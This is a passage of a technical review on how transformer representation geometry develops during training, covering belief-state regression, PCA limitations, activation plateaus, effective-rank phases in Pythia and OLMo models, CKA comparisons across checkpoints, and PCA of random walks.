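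This result needed the activation vectors of all layers, joined end to end, because no single layer represented the RRXOR belief states well. That makes sense for the final layer, which can discard distinctions that the next token doesn't depend on. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which can only reduce its error on the data used for the fit. RRXOR produces at most 1,278 different strings of up to ten tokens, far fewer than Mess3, so chance fits are a more serious concern. Shai and colleagues report the shuffled and held-out controls only for Mess3. Overfitting alone is unlikely to produce an $R^2$ of 0.95, but the claim that the geometry is spread across layers would be stronger with a held-out fit.

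A transformer can predict well without this geometry. Shai and colleagues cite one that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. So it is an empirical result that trained transformers learn a linear representation. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the belief states to compute its predictions, which would require interventions.

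### What PCA finds on the same process

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied Mess3 without a regression target. They trained one-layer transformers, again with a 64-dimensional residual stream, on versions of Mess3 with different values of $x$, the probability of moving to each of the other states, and $\alpha$, the probability that the token matches the new state. They then ran PCA on the trained networks' residual stream after attention and again after the MLP.

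In most cases, the first three PCA components held over 90 percent of the variance. The plots of the final residual stream resembled the belief fractal, and the plots after attention showed a different fractal that nobody had predicted. The table gives the percentage of variance on the first three components.

| Setting | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 54, 34, 9 | 96, 2, 1 |
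| $x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$ | 46, 42, 10 | 49, 27, 21 |
| $x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 53, 33, 7 | 65, 21, 11 |
| $x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.6$ | 41, 40, 9 | 46, 25, 18 |

The belief triangle has only two dimensions, and because Mess3 treats its three states alike, the belief states vary equally along both. For $\alpha=0.6$, the first two components after attention fit that pattern well. After the MLP, the first component is much larger than the second in every row, and in the first row it holds 96 percent of the variance. Unless the network stretches the triangle strongly in one direction, this component must represent something other than the belief states, which then account for only a few percent of the variance. Piotrowski and colleagues report slightly rotating the PCA axes in some cases to match directions from the theory. This is a reasonable way to get a clear picture, but it uses some knowledge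 of the answer in an otherwise unsupervised plot.

The unexpected fractal turned out to have a simple explanation. Exact Bayesian updating has to go through the tokens in order, with each step depending on the last. An attention head instead adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. Piotrowski and colleagues wrote down the best estimate that such a sum allows:

$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right).$$

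Here $\pi$ is the starting belief, $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, $T^{|z_s}$ is the transition matrix given that token, and $T$ is the transition matrix when the token is unknown. In Mess3, a token's influence shrinks by a factor of $1-3x$ with each step back, which is 0.55 for $x=0.15$, so a token three steps back counts about a sixth as much as the current one. The formula reproduces the intermediate fractal closely for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and less closely outside that range. The MLP then bends this shape into the final one.

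The formula also implies that when $x$ is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative and a token's influence should alternate in sign from one position to the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head should fail to reproduce this pattern. Single-head networks did perform worse in this range and represented the belief states incompletely, while networks with two heads matched the theory. This result supports the interpretation more strongly than the resemblance between the plots does, because the prediction was made in advance and did not depend on a choice of axes.

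### Supervised and unsupervised projections

A supervised projection such as the regression tests whether the activations encode a known quantity linearly. It is sensitive, but it cannot show how much of the variance that quantity accounts for. Suppose two of 64 directions carry the belief triangle with a variance of 1 each, and the other 62 carry unrelated information with a variance of 10 each. Regression recovers the triangle perfectly, although it makes up only 0.3 percent of the variance. A plot of the first two principal components would not show the triangle.

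PCA, by contrast, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not anyone expected them, which is how Piotrowski and colleagues found the fractal after attention. Regressing the same activations onto the correct belief states would have fitted them to the wrong target, with a moderate error. However, PCA does not identify what the shapes it finds represent.

For each checkpoint, a study could report both the regression's accuracy on held-out inputs and the share of total variance in the plane it selects, which would combine the advantages of regression and PCA. If accuracy rises before the share of variance does, the model represented the quantity before PCA could detect it.

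Regression requires known target values, which limits where the method can be used. Shai and colleagues used hidden Markov models with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expect the belief states for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could hold them only in compressed form. Computing the true belief states would also be intractable. For language models, researchers therefore have to regress onto labels they choose themselves, such as parts of speech, or use unsupervised projections.

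## Categories and stable regions that form during training

A synthetic grammar lies somewhere between these small tasks and natural language. Its designers know the correct category of every token, but no formula gives the shape the categories should take inside the network. Researchers can still ask when the tokens of a category begin to form a group. They group tokens or prompts whose vectors lie close together, or those from which the network makes nearly the same predictions. These two definitions do not always give the same groups.

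### A grammar with nested categories

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, built a language of four-token strings. Each string has one token from each of the categories M, N, P and Q, in that order, and each category contains 40 tokens. N, P and Q consist of two halves, such as Q1 and Q2. The halves of P and Q consist of two local categories each, such as Q11 and Q12, with ten tokens apiece. The grammar allows four kinds of string:

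| M | N | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| any M | N1 | P11 | Q11 |
| any M | N1 | P12 | Q12 |
| any M | N2 | P21 | Q21 |
| any M | N2 | P22 | Q22 |

An N1 token rules out half of the Q tokens, and a P11 token rules out all but ten. The grammar produces 320,000 strings, and the network trained on 95 percent of them. Wang and colleagues added a filler token, U, at the beginning or end of every string so that the network could not identify a category from position alone.

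They wanted to know whether a network learns small categories first and then merges them, or learns broad ones first and then divides them. They trained a very small transformer, with one layer, one attention head and only four numbers per token, and saved it every 1,000 steps for 150,000 steps. As in the modular addition plots, they plotted token embeddings, which are weights rather than activations. They trained one autoencoder on the embeddings of all P and Q tokens from all 150 checkpoints. An autoencoder of this kind compresses the four numbers to two, which serve as the plot's coordinates, and is trained to reconstruct the original four from them. This pooled fit gives every frame the same projection, so a change between two frames can't come from the projection.

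The first frame showed no groups. At step 24,000, P and Q tokens had separated, with no visible structure inside either group. The halves were separate at step 69,000, and all eight local categories were separate at step 134,000.

These plots come from a single training run, and Wang and colleagues judged the stages by eye. They report no numerical cluster score for the original four-dimensional embeddings, although one would be easy to compute, and no null model, such as the same plots with shuffled category labels. The untrained first frame partly makes up for the missing null model, since it shows that the groups were not there from the start. The order of the stages seems more reliable than their timing, because an autoencoder lowers its error mostly by reproducing large differences. A small separation between local categories could therefore exist in four dimensions well before it becomes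 visible in two.

The evidence from other seeds concerns the networks' predictions. Wang and colleagues trained 100 more networks and gave them strings from outside the training data, with the Q token missing. For a string such as M N1 P11, they separately summed the probabilities that the network gave to all Q tokens, to the Q1 tokens and to the Q11 tokens. On average, the total for Q rose first, then Q1, then Q11. They found the same pattern for all six possible orders of M, N and P, with ten networks for each.

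Part of this result follows from how the categories are nested. Q11 lies inside Q1, which lies inside Q, so the total for a smaller category can never exceed the total for a larger one. If a network learned all three levels at once, the three curves would rise together, so the gap between them is the evidence that broad categories come first. A network that has learned only that some Q token comes next should give totals of about 1 for Q, 0.5 for Q1 and 0.25 for Q11.

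The ranking of individual tokens supports the same conclusion more directly. At step 15,000, one network given an M N1 P11 string ranked all 40 Q tokens above every other token. It ranked some tokens from Q12, Q21 and Q22 above some from Q11, although it had never seen them after such a string. Wang and colleagues call this over-generalisation, and note that the network did not also favour N or P tokens, which were equally absent from that position in training.

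### Why broad categories might come first

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, offer a mathematical explanation. Take a table $S$ with a row for each of $V$ words and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's mean and applying the singular value decomposition gives

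$$\tilde S = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{V}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)S = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Each term links a contrast between words, $u_k$, to a contrast between contexts, $v_k$. In a small example about organisms, the term with the largest singular value $\sigma_k$ separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. In a simplified model of training, with squared error and context vectors that can move freely, the network learns terms with larger singular values faster. It learns broad categories first if many of their words share contexts.

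This does not fully explain the synthetic grammar. Tokens from Q11 and Q12 never follow the same complete context, so the contrast between Q1 and Q2 has almost the same singular value as the contrast between Q11 and Q12. Under the simplified model, the network would learn both contrasts at the same rate. A real transformer has to compute its context vector from the earlier tokens, which may explain why it learns them at different rates. It can identify the correct half of Q from either the N token or the P token, but it can identify the local category only from the P token.

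Some evidence suggests that broad categories also form early in training on natural language. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, through 450 checkpoints. They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell" with verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", in sentences where the next words were "to the". For each verb, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over many sentences. They then measured how much these averages differed between verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

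The two classes of verbs began to separate about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to differ, and the separation was clear by step 300. For another pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray" followed by "with the", both changes began at the same time. Jian and Manning confirmed the behaviour in three seeds. They also built a comparison model from simple word counts, in which individual verbs diverged before the classes did. The order in GPT-2 therefore does not follow automatically from the text. However, the sentences came from real text, and their other words probably differ between classes too. An early model might separate "go" from "give" partly because sentences about motion mention more places.

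### Flat outputs and sudden jumps

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for groups in the residual stream itself, using the model's output to find their edges. They ran two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Call these vectors $A$ and $B$. They then ran the first prompt again with a mixture of the two vectors in place of $A$, and measured how far the output moved:

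$$d(\alpha) = \bigl\| F_A(A) - F_A\bigl(A + \alpha(B-A)\bigr)\bigr\|_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $F_A$ runs the remaining layers on the first prompt and returns the residual stream after the last layer. Janiak and colleagues computed $d$ at 50 values of $\alpha$ and divided by $d(1)$, so that every curve ends at 1. If the output changes at a constant rate, the curve is a straight line with slope 1.

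One pair of prompts consisted of "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". The curve stayed nearly flat, jumped, and became nearly flat again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and later researchers often call them activation plateaus.

To see how common this is, they sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and tested two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion parameters) and three Qwen2 models (0.5 to 7 billion). In both families, the steepest part of the curve was steeper in larger models. They repeated the test on checkpoints of both OLMo models. The curves were nearly straight before training and sharpened as it progressed, although the sharpening levelled off earlier in the smaller model.

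Mixing could produce a little of this by itself. A straight line between two vectors passes closer to the origin than either end, so the vector's direction changes fastest in the middle. Normalisation layers respond mainly to direction. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, this gives a maximum slope of only about 1.3. The nearly straight curves in untrained models are also evidence that the jumps come from training.

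Sharper curves could mean that the model has more regions or that existing regions have sharper edges. To investigate, Janiak and colleagues took the plane through three recorded vectors and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of the three. They plotted points by their positions in this plane, without using PCA or UMAP. For OLMo-7B, the plane changed from a smooth blend of colours before training to solid patches with increasingly sharp borders, and regions appeared to split in a few planes. But a plane covers very little of a 4,096-dimensional space, so these plots can't show how many regions there are or their full size.

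### Do similar prompts share a region?

The evidence that regions correspond to meaning is much weaker than the evidence for sharpening. Janiak and colleagues wrote three pairs of dissimilar prompts and three pairs of similar ones, such as a pair about clouds of "mist" and "dust". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for the similar pairs were nearly straight, which they interpret as a sign that both prompts in a pair lie in the same region. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

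Janiak and colleagues also sorted a large number of random pairs by steepest slope. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. They treat this as support for a link with meaning, but many of the low-slope pairs have little in common except a final "the" or a comma. The experiment replaces only the vector at the last token, after a single layer, and keeps the rest of the first prompt, so replacing one "the" with another should change little, whatever the passages are about. A better test would compare synonyms and unrelated words across many prompts while holding the rest of the text fixed. An abstract for a workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), makes only the weaker claim that the regions may correspond to semantic distinctions.

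### Later work on stable regions

Later experiments have mostly examined finished models. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, moved between vectors in GPT-2 Large along an arc, which avoids the shortening described above, and still found plateaus. The plateaus became flatter, and the jumps sharper, as more layers lay between the change and the measurement. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves.

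Plateaus seem to depend on starting from a vector that the model actually produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These vectors did not have plateaus like those around real activations. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes a possibly related effect. After researchers displaced residual-stream vectors, later layers partly returned them to their usual path, most reliably when the displacement was in a middle layer.

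Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether some directions lead out of a plateau sooner than others. They obtained candidate directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the differences between their activations. They then turned other activation vectors towards one candidate, or towards a mixture of two, until the output had changed by a set amount. They modelled the response to a displacement $v$ as a function of

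$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot v|^p,$$

where the $f_i$ are the candidate directions and the $w_i$ their sensitivities. With $p=2$, a mixture works as well as a single direction once each has been scaled by its sensitivity. With a larger $p$, the mixture has to go further. In Gemma-2-9B the median for the matched-prompt directions was 2.30, which means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 5 percent further. This is a small effect, but matched-prompt directions also gave values above 2 in five other models.

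For PCA directions the average was 2.03, about the same as for random directions, which gives no reason to think the output is especially sensitive to changes along the axes of a PCA plot. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour the explanation that networks correct small errors while preserving meaningful features. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect general robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual vectors back towards where real activations lie.

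### Distance and output as definitions of a group

Nonaka (2026) formally defines a plateau in the student thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*. The definition starts with the set of all activation vectors whose output lies within a chosen radius $r$ of the output for activation $a$. The plateau of $a$ is the connected part of this set that contains $a$. Two prompts can therefore have the same output and still lie on different plateaus, if every path between their activations passes through outputs more than $r$ away from the shared output.

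The plateau for a larger radius $r$ contains the plateau for a smaller one, so the groups depend on the choice of $r$. The groups can also overlap. If three prompts have outputs at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and $r$ is 1.5, the middle output is within $r$ of the other two, but those two are more than $r$ apart. When the jumps are sharp, a wide range of radii gives the same groups. In an untrained model with nearly straight curves, almost any grouping by output is arbitrary. Researchers who compare checkpoints this way should therefore report results for several radii.

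Clustering activation vectors by distance can give different groups again. Suppose three vectors lie at 1, 5 and 6 on a line, and the output jumps at 5.5. Clustering by distance groups 5 with 6, even though 5 is on the same side of the jump as 1. Something like this may happen with two almost identical prompts from Janiak and colleagues, about picking up the phone to call "her" or "him". The model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him", and the output jumps between the two vectors, but they do not report how far apart the vectors are.

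The synthetic grammar contains the opposite mismatch. A Q token is followed by either a U token or the end of the string, depending on whether a U token has already appeared. This rule is the same for all 40 Q tokens, so they form a single group when sorted by what the network should predict next, but their embeddings had formed four separate clusters by step 134,000.

The likely reason is that the network uses one table of embeddings both to read tokens and to predict them, as GPT-2 does, although Wang and colleagues do not say so. The embedding of a Q11 token then has to make that token probable after P11, which sets it apart from the tokens of Q12. If the network had a separate table for reading, nothing in training would push the four groups apart in that table. The vectors do differ between clusters, but the differences reflect which tokens come before a Q token, not what the network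 should predict after it.

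## Pythia and OLMo: how activation variance spreads and contracts during pretraining

Ordinary text doesn't come with known categories, so language model researchers often measure the overall shape of the activations instead of looking for particular groups. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the whole PCA spectrum through training, instead of plotting two components, to see how many directions the activations spread over and how that number changes.

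Li and colleagues used two families of models with public checkpoints. The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each has 154 checkpoints. The original Pythia runs all used the same English text in the same order. The OLMo-2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have a different architecture, tokenizer and training text. They ran 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's vector at the last token. Each passage contributes one point, so the spectrum measures differences between passages.

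### Effective rank and the decay exponent

Let $p_i$ be the explained variance of component $i$, its share of the total. The effective rank, which Li and colleagues call RankMe, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

It equals the number of dimensions when all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 when nearly all the variance lies along one direction.

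Li and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means variance falls off faster from one component to the next. The table gives both measures for a four-dimensional example.

| Decay exponent $\alpha$ | Shares of variance (percent) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 48, 24, 16, 12 | 3.5 |
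| 2 | 70, 18, 8, 4 | 2.4 |

Rotating or rescaling all the vectors changes neither measure, so checkpoints can be compared without aligning them. However, two checkpoints can have the same effective rank even if their activations vary along entirely different directions.

A single strong direction can also greatly change the effective rank. Suppose 100 directions have a variance of 1 each, which gives an effective rank of 100. If one more direction with a variance of 100 appears, the effective rank drops to 20, even though the original 100 are unchanged. A fall in effective rank can therefore mean that variance shrank in most directions, that it grew in one, or that a few vectors became very long.

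### Three phases

In both families, effective rank collapsed at the start of training, while the learning rate was still ramping up. It then grew two- to threefold and later shrank. The decay exponent moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call the three phases "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". During the collapse, the models produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. OLMo-2 7B still did this at step 1,000.

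The pattern also appeared in intermediate layers, in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters, and with other text datasets. The phases remained when Li and colleagues varied the number and length of the passages for OLMo-2 1B. There may be more than three phases, since OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found the same expansion and contraction in a 254-million-parameter model with the Qwen3 architecture. They trained it themselves on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The turning point came at different times in different layers. Their finding is useful support because the model, text and training code were all different, although it comes from one full run per training condition.

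Effective rank does not depend on the choice of axes, so the phases can't come from that choice. It is less certain whether they describe most directions or only the strongest few. Li and colleagues describe the contraction as a loss of variance in the weaker directions, but they do not report the effective rank without the top components, which would be an easy check.

### Memorisation and question answering

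Li and colleagues compared the phases with two kinds of behaviour in Pythia models of 1 billion parameters and up. To measure memorisation, they used a reference model that predicts each token by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data and counting which tokens followed it. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this model relied on runs of five tokens or fewer in 89 percent of cases. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the reference model and the Pythia model assign to the answers.

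The score rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time the score levelled off, so most of the improvement came during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout both phases.

Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short word patterns while the activations expand, and longer-range dependencies while the activations contract. The timing fits this conclusion, but TriviaQA mostly tests knowledge of facts, so a model might improve on it without making better use of distant context.

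Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 in the Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. These correlations are hard to interpret because accuracy rose in both phases while effective rank rose in one and fell in the other, so the coefficients depend on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so the reported p-values are too low. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

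A language model's behaviour depends on its unembedding matrix as well as its activations. This matrix has one row $w_v$ for every token $v$, and the token's logit is the dot product $h\cdot w_v$ with the final hidden vector $h$. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed that the matrix can lag behind the activations early in training. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier trained on the hidden vectors could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance level. A behaviour that appears during the expansion may therefore reflect a change in the unembedding, with the relevant information already present in the activations.

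Changing the training data gives slightly stronger evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of the spectrum either. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on formal logic before any natural language. Its effective rank later fell lower than that of a model trained without logic, and it scored 87.4 percent on a set of language tasks, compared with 77.3 percent. Learning logic first could have raised the score and lowered the effective rank independently.

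Contraction does not always come with better results. Li and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through later training, and its effective rank fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After this stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. To test directly whether effective rank affects behaviour, researchers could add a penalty on it during training and keep everything else fixed.

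### A toy model of expansion and contraction

To find out what might produce the phases, Li and colleagues studied a model with two linear maps. One turns each input into a feature vector, and the other, $W$, turns the features into a score for each class. Like a language model, it is trained to minimize cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises.

Let $F$ hold the feature vectors of the training examples, one per row. Let $A$ hold the prediction errors, meaning the predicted probability of each class minus 1 if that class is correct. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the two matrices by

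$$\dot F = -\eta A W^{\top}, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^{\top} A.$$

If $F^{\top}F = WW^{\top}$ at the start, the two matrices keep the same singular values throughout, and each one changes at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_k = \eta\, g_k\, \sigma_k,$$

where $g_k$ measures how well the remaining errors line up with direction $k$. Directions that are already strong tend to grow faster. This alone does not change the effective rank, because if $g_k$ were the same for every direction, all of them would grow by the same percentage and the shares of variance would stay as they were. The phases must come from differences in $g_k$, and Li and colleagues demonstrated them by simulation.

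The simulation had fewer feature dimensions than classes, and some classes were more common than others. The common classes separated first. As the model became more confident about them, the features spread out and effective rank rose. When the rare classes began to separate, no unused directions were left. The model placed much of the new information along its stronger direction, which grew faster than the other, and effective rank fell.

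The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common or when the model had three feature dimensions for four classes. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, effective rank rose and then levelled off.

Language models meet both conditions. Some tokens are far more frequent than others, and Pythia-1B has 2,048 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. The toy model therefore offers a plausible mechanism, but it has no attention or nonlinear layers, and its inputs are perpendicular to one another, so learning one example never affects the features of another. Training small transformers on artificial text with equally frequent tokens would be a good next test.

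### What the top components leave out

In the experiment that matters most for two-dimensional plots, Li and colleagues removed the top 10 or top 50 principal directions from the activations, or kept only those directions, and measured accuracy on SciQ again. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

| Model | Unchanged | Without top 10 | Only top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 50 |
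|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.835 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.970 | 0.308 |

The two axes of a PCA plot are among the top 10 directions. The models answered the science questions about as well without those 10 directions, and could not answer them with those 10 alone. A plot of the first two components could therefore show a clear pattern that is irrelevant to how the model answers these questions.

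Li and colleagues do not state the layer or the checkpoint for this experiment. Their other measurements use the last layer, so this one probably does too, and the accuracies suggest a late checkpoint. The result may not hold for earlier layers, because the layers after them could compensate for a missing direction or depend on it heavily.

The experiment also compares very different numbers of directions. Removing the top 10 of Pythia-1B's 2,048 directions leaves 2,038, while the "only" condition keeps just 10. Ten random directions would probably fail on their own too, but Li and colleagues report no such control. The low scores in the "only" columns therefore show that 10 or 50 directions are too few, but provide little evidence about the top ones in particular.

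The scores without the top directions are more informative, but multiple-choice tests may understate the effect of these directions. A direction that raises or lowers the logits of all four answers equally does not change which one the model picks. It could still affect predictions on ordinary text, where the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

A few directions can be enough for a task if researchers choose them for that task instead of by variance. To test subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, He et al. read hidden vectors from step 1,000 through a sparse reconstruction of the final unembedding matrix, which gave an accuracy of 0.900. They then selected the eight directions that contributed most on one half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 0.938 with only these eight directions and 0.487, about chance, without them.

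### Can one projection serve all checkpoints?

We can't answer this question with effective rank, because it doesn't measure which directions carry the variance. He et al. provide some evidence, though from the weights of the unembedding matrix rather than from activations. They fitted a single 256-dimensional subspace to the token rows from many checkpoints together. It explained 41% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 23% in Pythia-1B.

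They compared this with a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder but fitted to the weights. Each token keeps the same basic code throughout training. Each dictionary feature has a separate direction at every checkpoint and can switch off at some of them. The dictionaries explained 92% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 86% in Pythia-1B.

The main problem with a fixed projection seems to be that the rows spread over very many directions at every checkpoint, which no small projection can capture. PCA does poorly even when fitted to one checkpoint at a time. At the last checkpoint, 512 components explained only between 0.256 and 0.405 of the variance in models with 2,048 or more dimensions. Pythia-1B would need roughly 1,400 to 1,700 components to match its dictionary. This comparison does not establish that a fixed projection fails because the directions move, since the dictionary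 is also far more flexible than 256 fixed directions. It has 24,576 features and uses a few hundred of them for each row.

How far the top directions turn between neighbouring checkpoints is better evidence of movement. In the Pythia models, the subspace spanned by the top 10 directions moved most between steps 128 and 512, then became much more stable. The largest reorganisation on a separate measure, based on the dictionaries, came slightly later, between steps 512 and about 1,600, or around 1 percent of the way through training. If activations behave similarly, a pooled fit is risky mainly in that early period.

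He and colleagues also tested activations and unembedding together by applying one checkpoint's unembedding matrix to another's hidden vectors. The matrix from step 1,000 predicted the next token from step-256 vectors better than the step-256 matrix did, lowering the loss by 1.50 nats (units of log probability). The step-256 vectors must therefore already have pointed partly in directions that the later model could read, and some directions persist even through the period of fastest change.

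An uncentred PCA of these rows would mainly show their mean. Late in training, the average row of the unembedding matrix pointed almost exactly along the first singular direction of the uncentred matrix in Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B.

### Similarity between checkpoints

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations without a projection. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activation vectors for the same tokens at two checkpoints. The linear version is

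$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotating either set of vectors, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves the result unchanged. Two checkpoints that differ only by a 90-degree turn, as in the four-token example earlier, have a CKA of exactly 1.

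*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used CKA to compare each checkpoint of five Pythia models with the last one. The comparison used attention and MLP outputs, not the residual stream. After 20 percent of training, the average CKA in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for the MLP and 0.7 for attention. It was about 0.5 in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. Earlier layers settled sooner than later ones at every model size.

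Two checkpoints can have high CKA and still differ greatly, because the formula gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. In the cloud with one direction of variance 100 and 100 directions of variance 1, suppose two checkpoints agree perfectly along the strong direction and are completely unrelated along the others. Half the variance then has nothing in common, yet CKA is 0.99. In the SciQ experiment, the strongest directions were the ones the models could do without. A layer that looks nearly finished by CKA may therefore still be changing in ways that affect the answers.

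Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that layers settled earlier when their weight matrices had a high effective rank relative to their size. They computed this rank from the singular values of the weights, so the values are not comparable with those for activations. The relation was strong for attention at all model sizes, but weak for the MLP in the larger models. They chose the cut-offs for "early" and "high" by hand, and describe the result as purely correlational.

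### Do the patterns recur across seeds?

The original Pythia models were trained on data in the same order, so agreement between sizes could partly reflect the data and its order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each with new initial weights and a new data order. Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size.

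Many aspects of training were similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations for seven tasks, such as identifying parts of speech. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had nearly levelled off by step 10,000 for most tasks, with little variation between seeds. They also measured the angle between the classifiers' subspaces at consecutive checkpoints. It grew until about step 1,000, stayed high until step 10,000, and then fell to around 20 degrees. The angle roughly followed the learning rate, so the activations may have settled partly because the updates became smaller.

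Models with similar curves could still differ in their answers. Different seeds of the same size usually reached similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, scoring about 0.5 at the end of training on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters failed, with sudden spikes in the loss. To compare runs, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their norm and variance, and fitted a five-state hidden Markov model to the sequence. Normal runs passed through the states in a fixed order. The two failed runs left this order long before their test scores dropped, and returned to an earlier state. However, reliably predicting final performance from the states took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation.

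Van der Wal and colleagues did not compare PCA spectra between seeds, so it is still unknown how much the timing of the collapse, expansion and contraction varies from seed to seed. Cheng and colleagues found a consistent pattern of similarity between layers across three seeds of their model, but they trained these for only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of their full run. The PolyPythias checkpoints are public, and computing effective rank for all ten seeds at each size would take fairly little compute.

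## Training paths compared with random walks

In the plots so far, each checkpoint contributed many points, one for every token or passage. Researchers also reduce a whole checkpoint to a single point. They join everything they measured at that checkpoint, such as all the weights or all the outputs on a fixed set of inputs, into one long vector. They then run PCA on the vectors from all checkpoints and connect the points in order, so that training appears as a path. (The three phases of effective rank in Pythia and OLMo-2 don't depend on such a path, since they come from a separate spectrum at each checkpoint.)

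Training paths are often smooth curves with one clear bend. A random walk produces the same kind of curve, even though it has no stages.

### The principal components of a random walk

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to the path of a point that moves at random. Each step adds a random vector to the point's position, always drawn from the same distribution with mean zero. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, and the randomness is spread over most of those dimensions, any two steps are almost perpendicular and all steps have almost the same length, taken here to be 1.

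Let $G$ be the table of dot products between the $n$ centred positions. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a factor of $n$, and its eigenvectors give the path's coordinates over time. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find them with a limiting argument for long walks. A shorter route starts from the matrix $D$ that turns the $n$ positions into the $n-1$ steps between them. Because the steps are perpendicular and have length 1, $G$ is the inverse of $D^{\top}D$ for sequences with mean zero. The two matrices therefore share their eigenvectors $u$, which satisfy

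$$2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1} = \mu\, u_t$$

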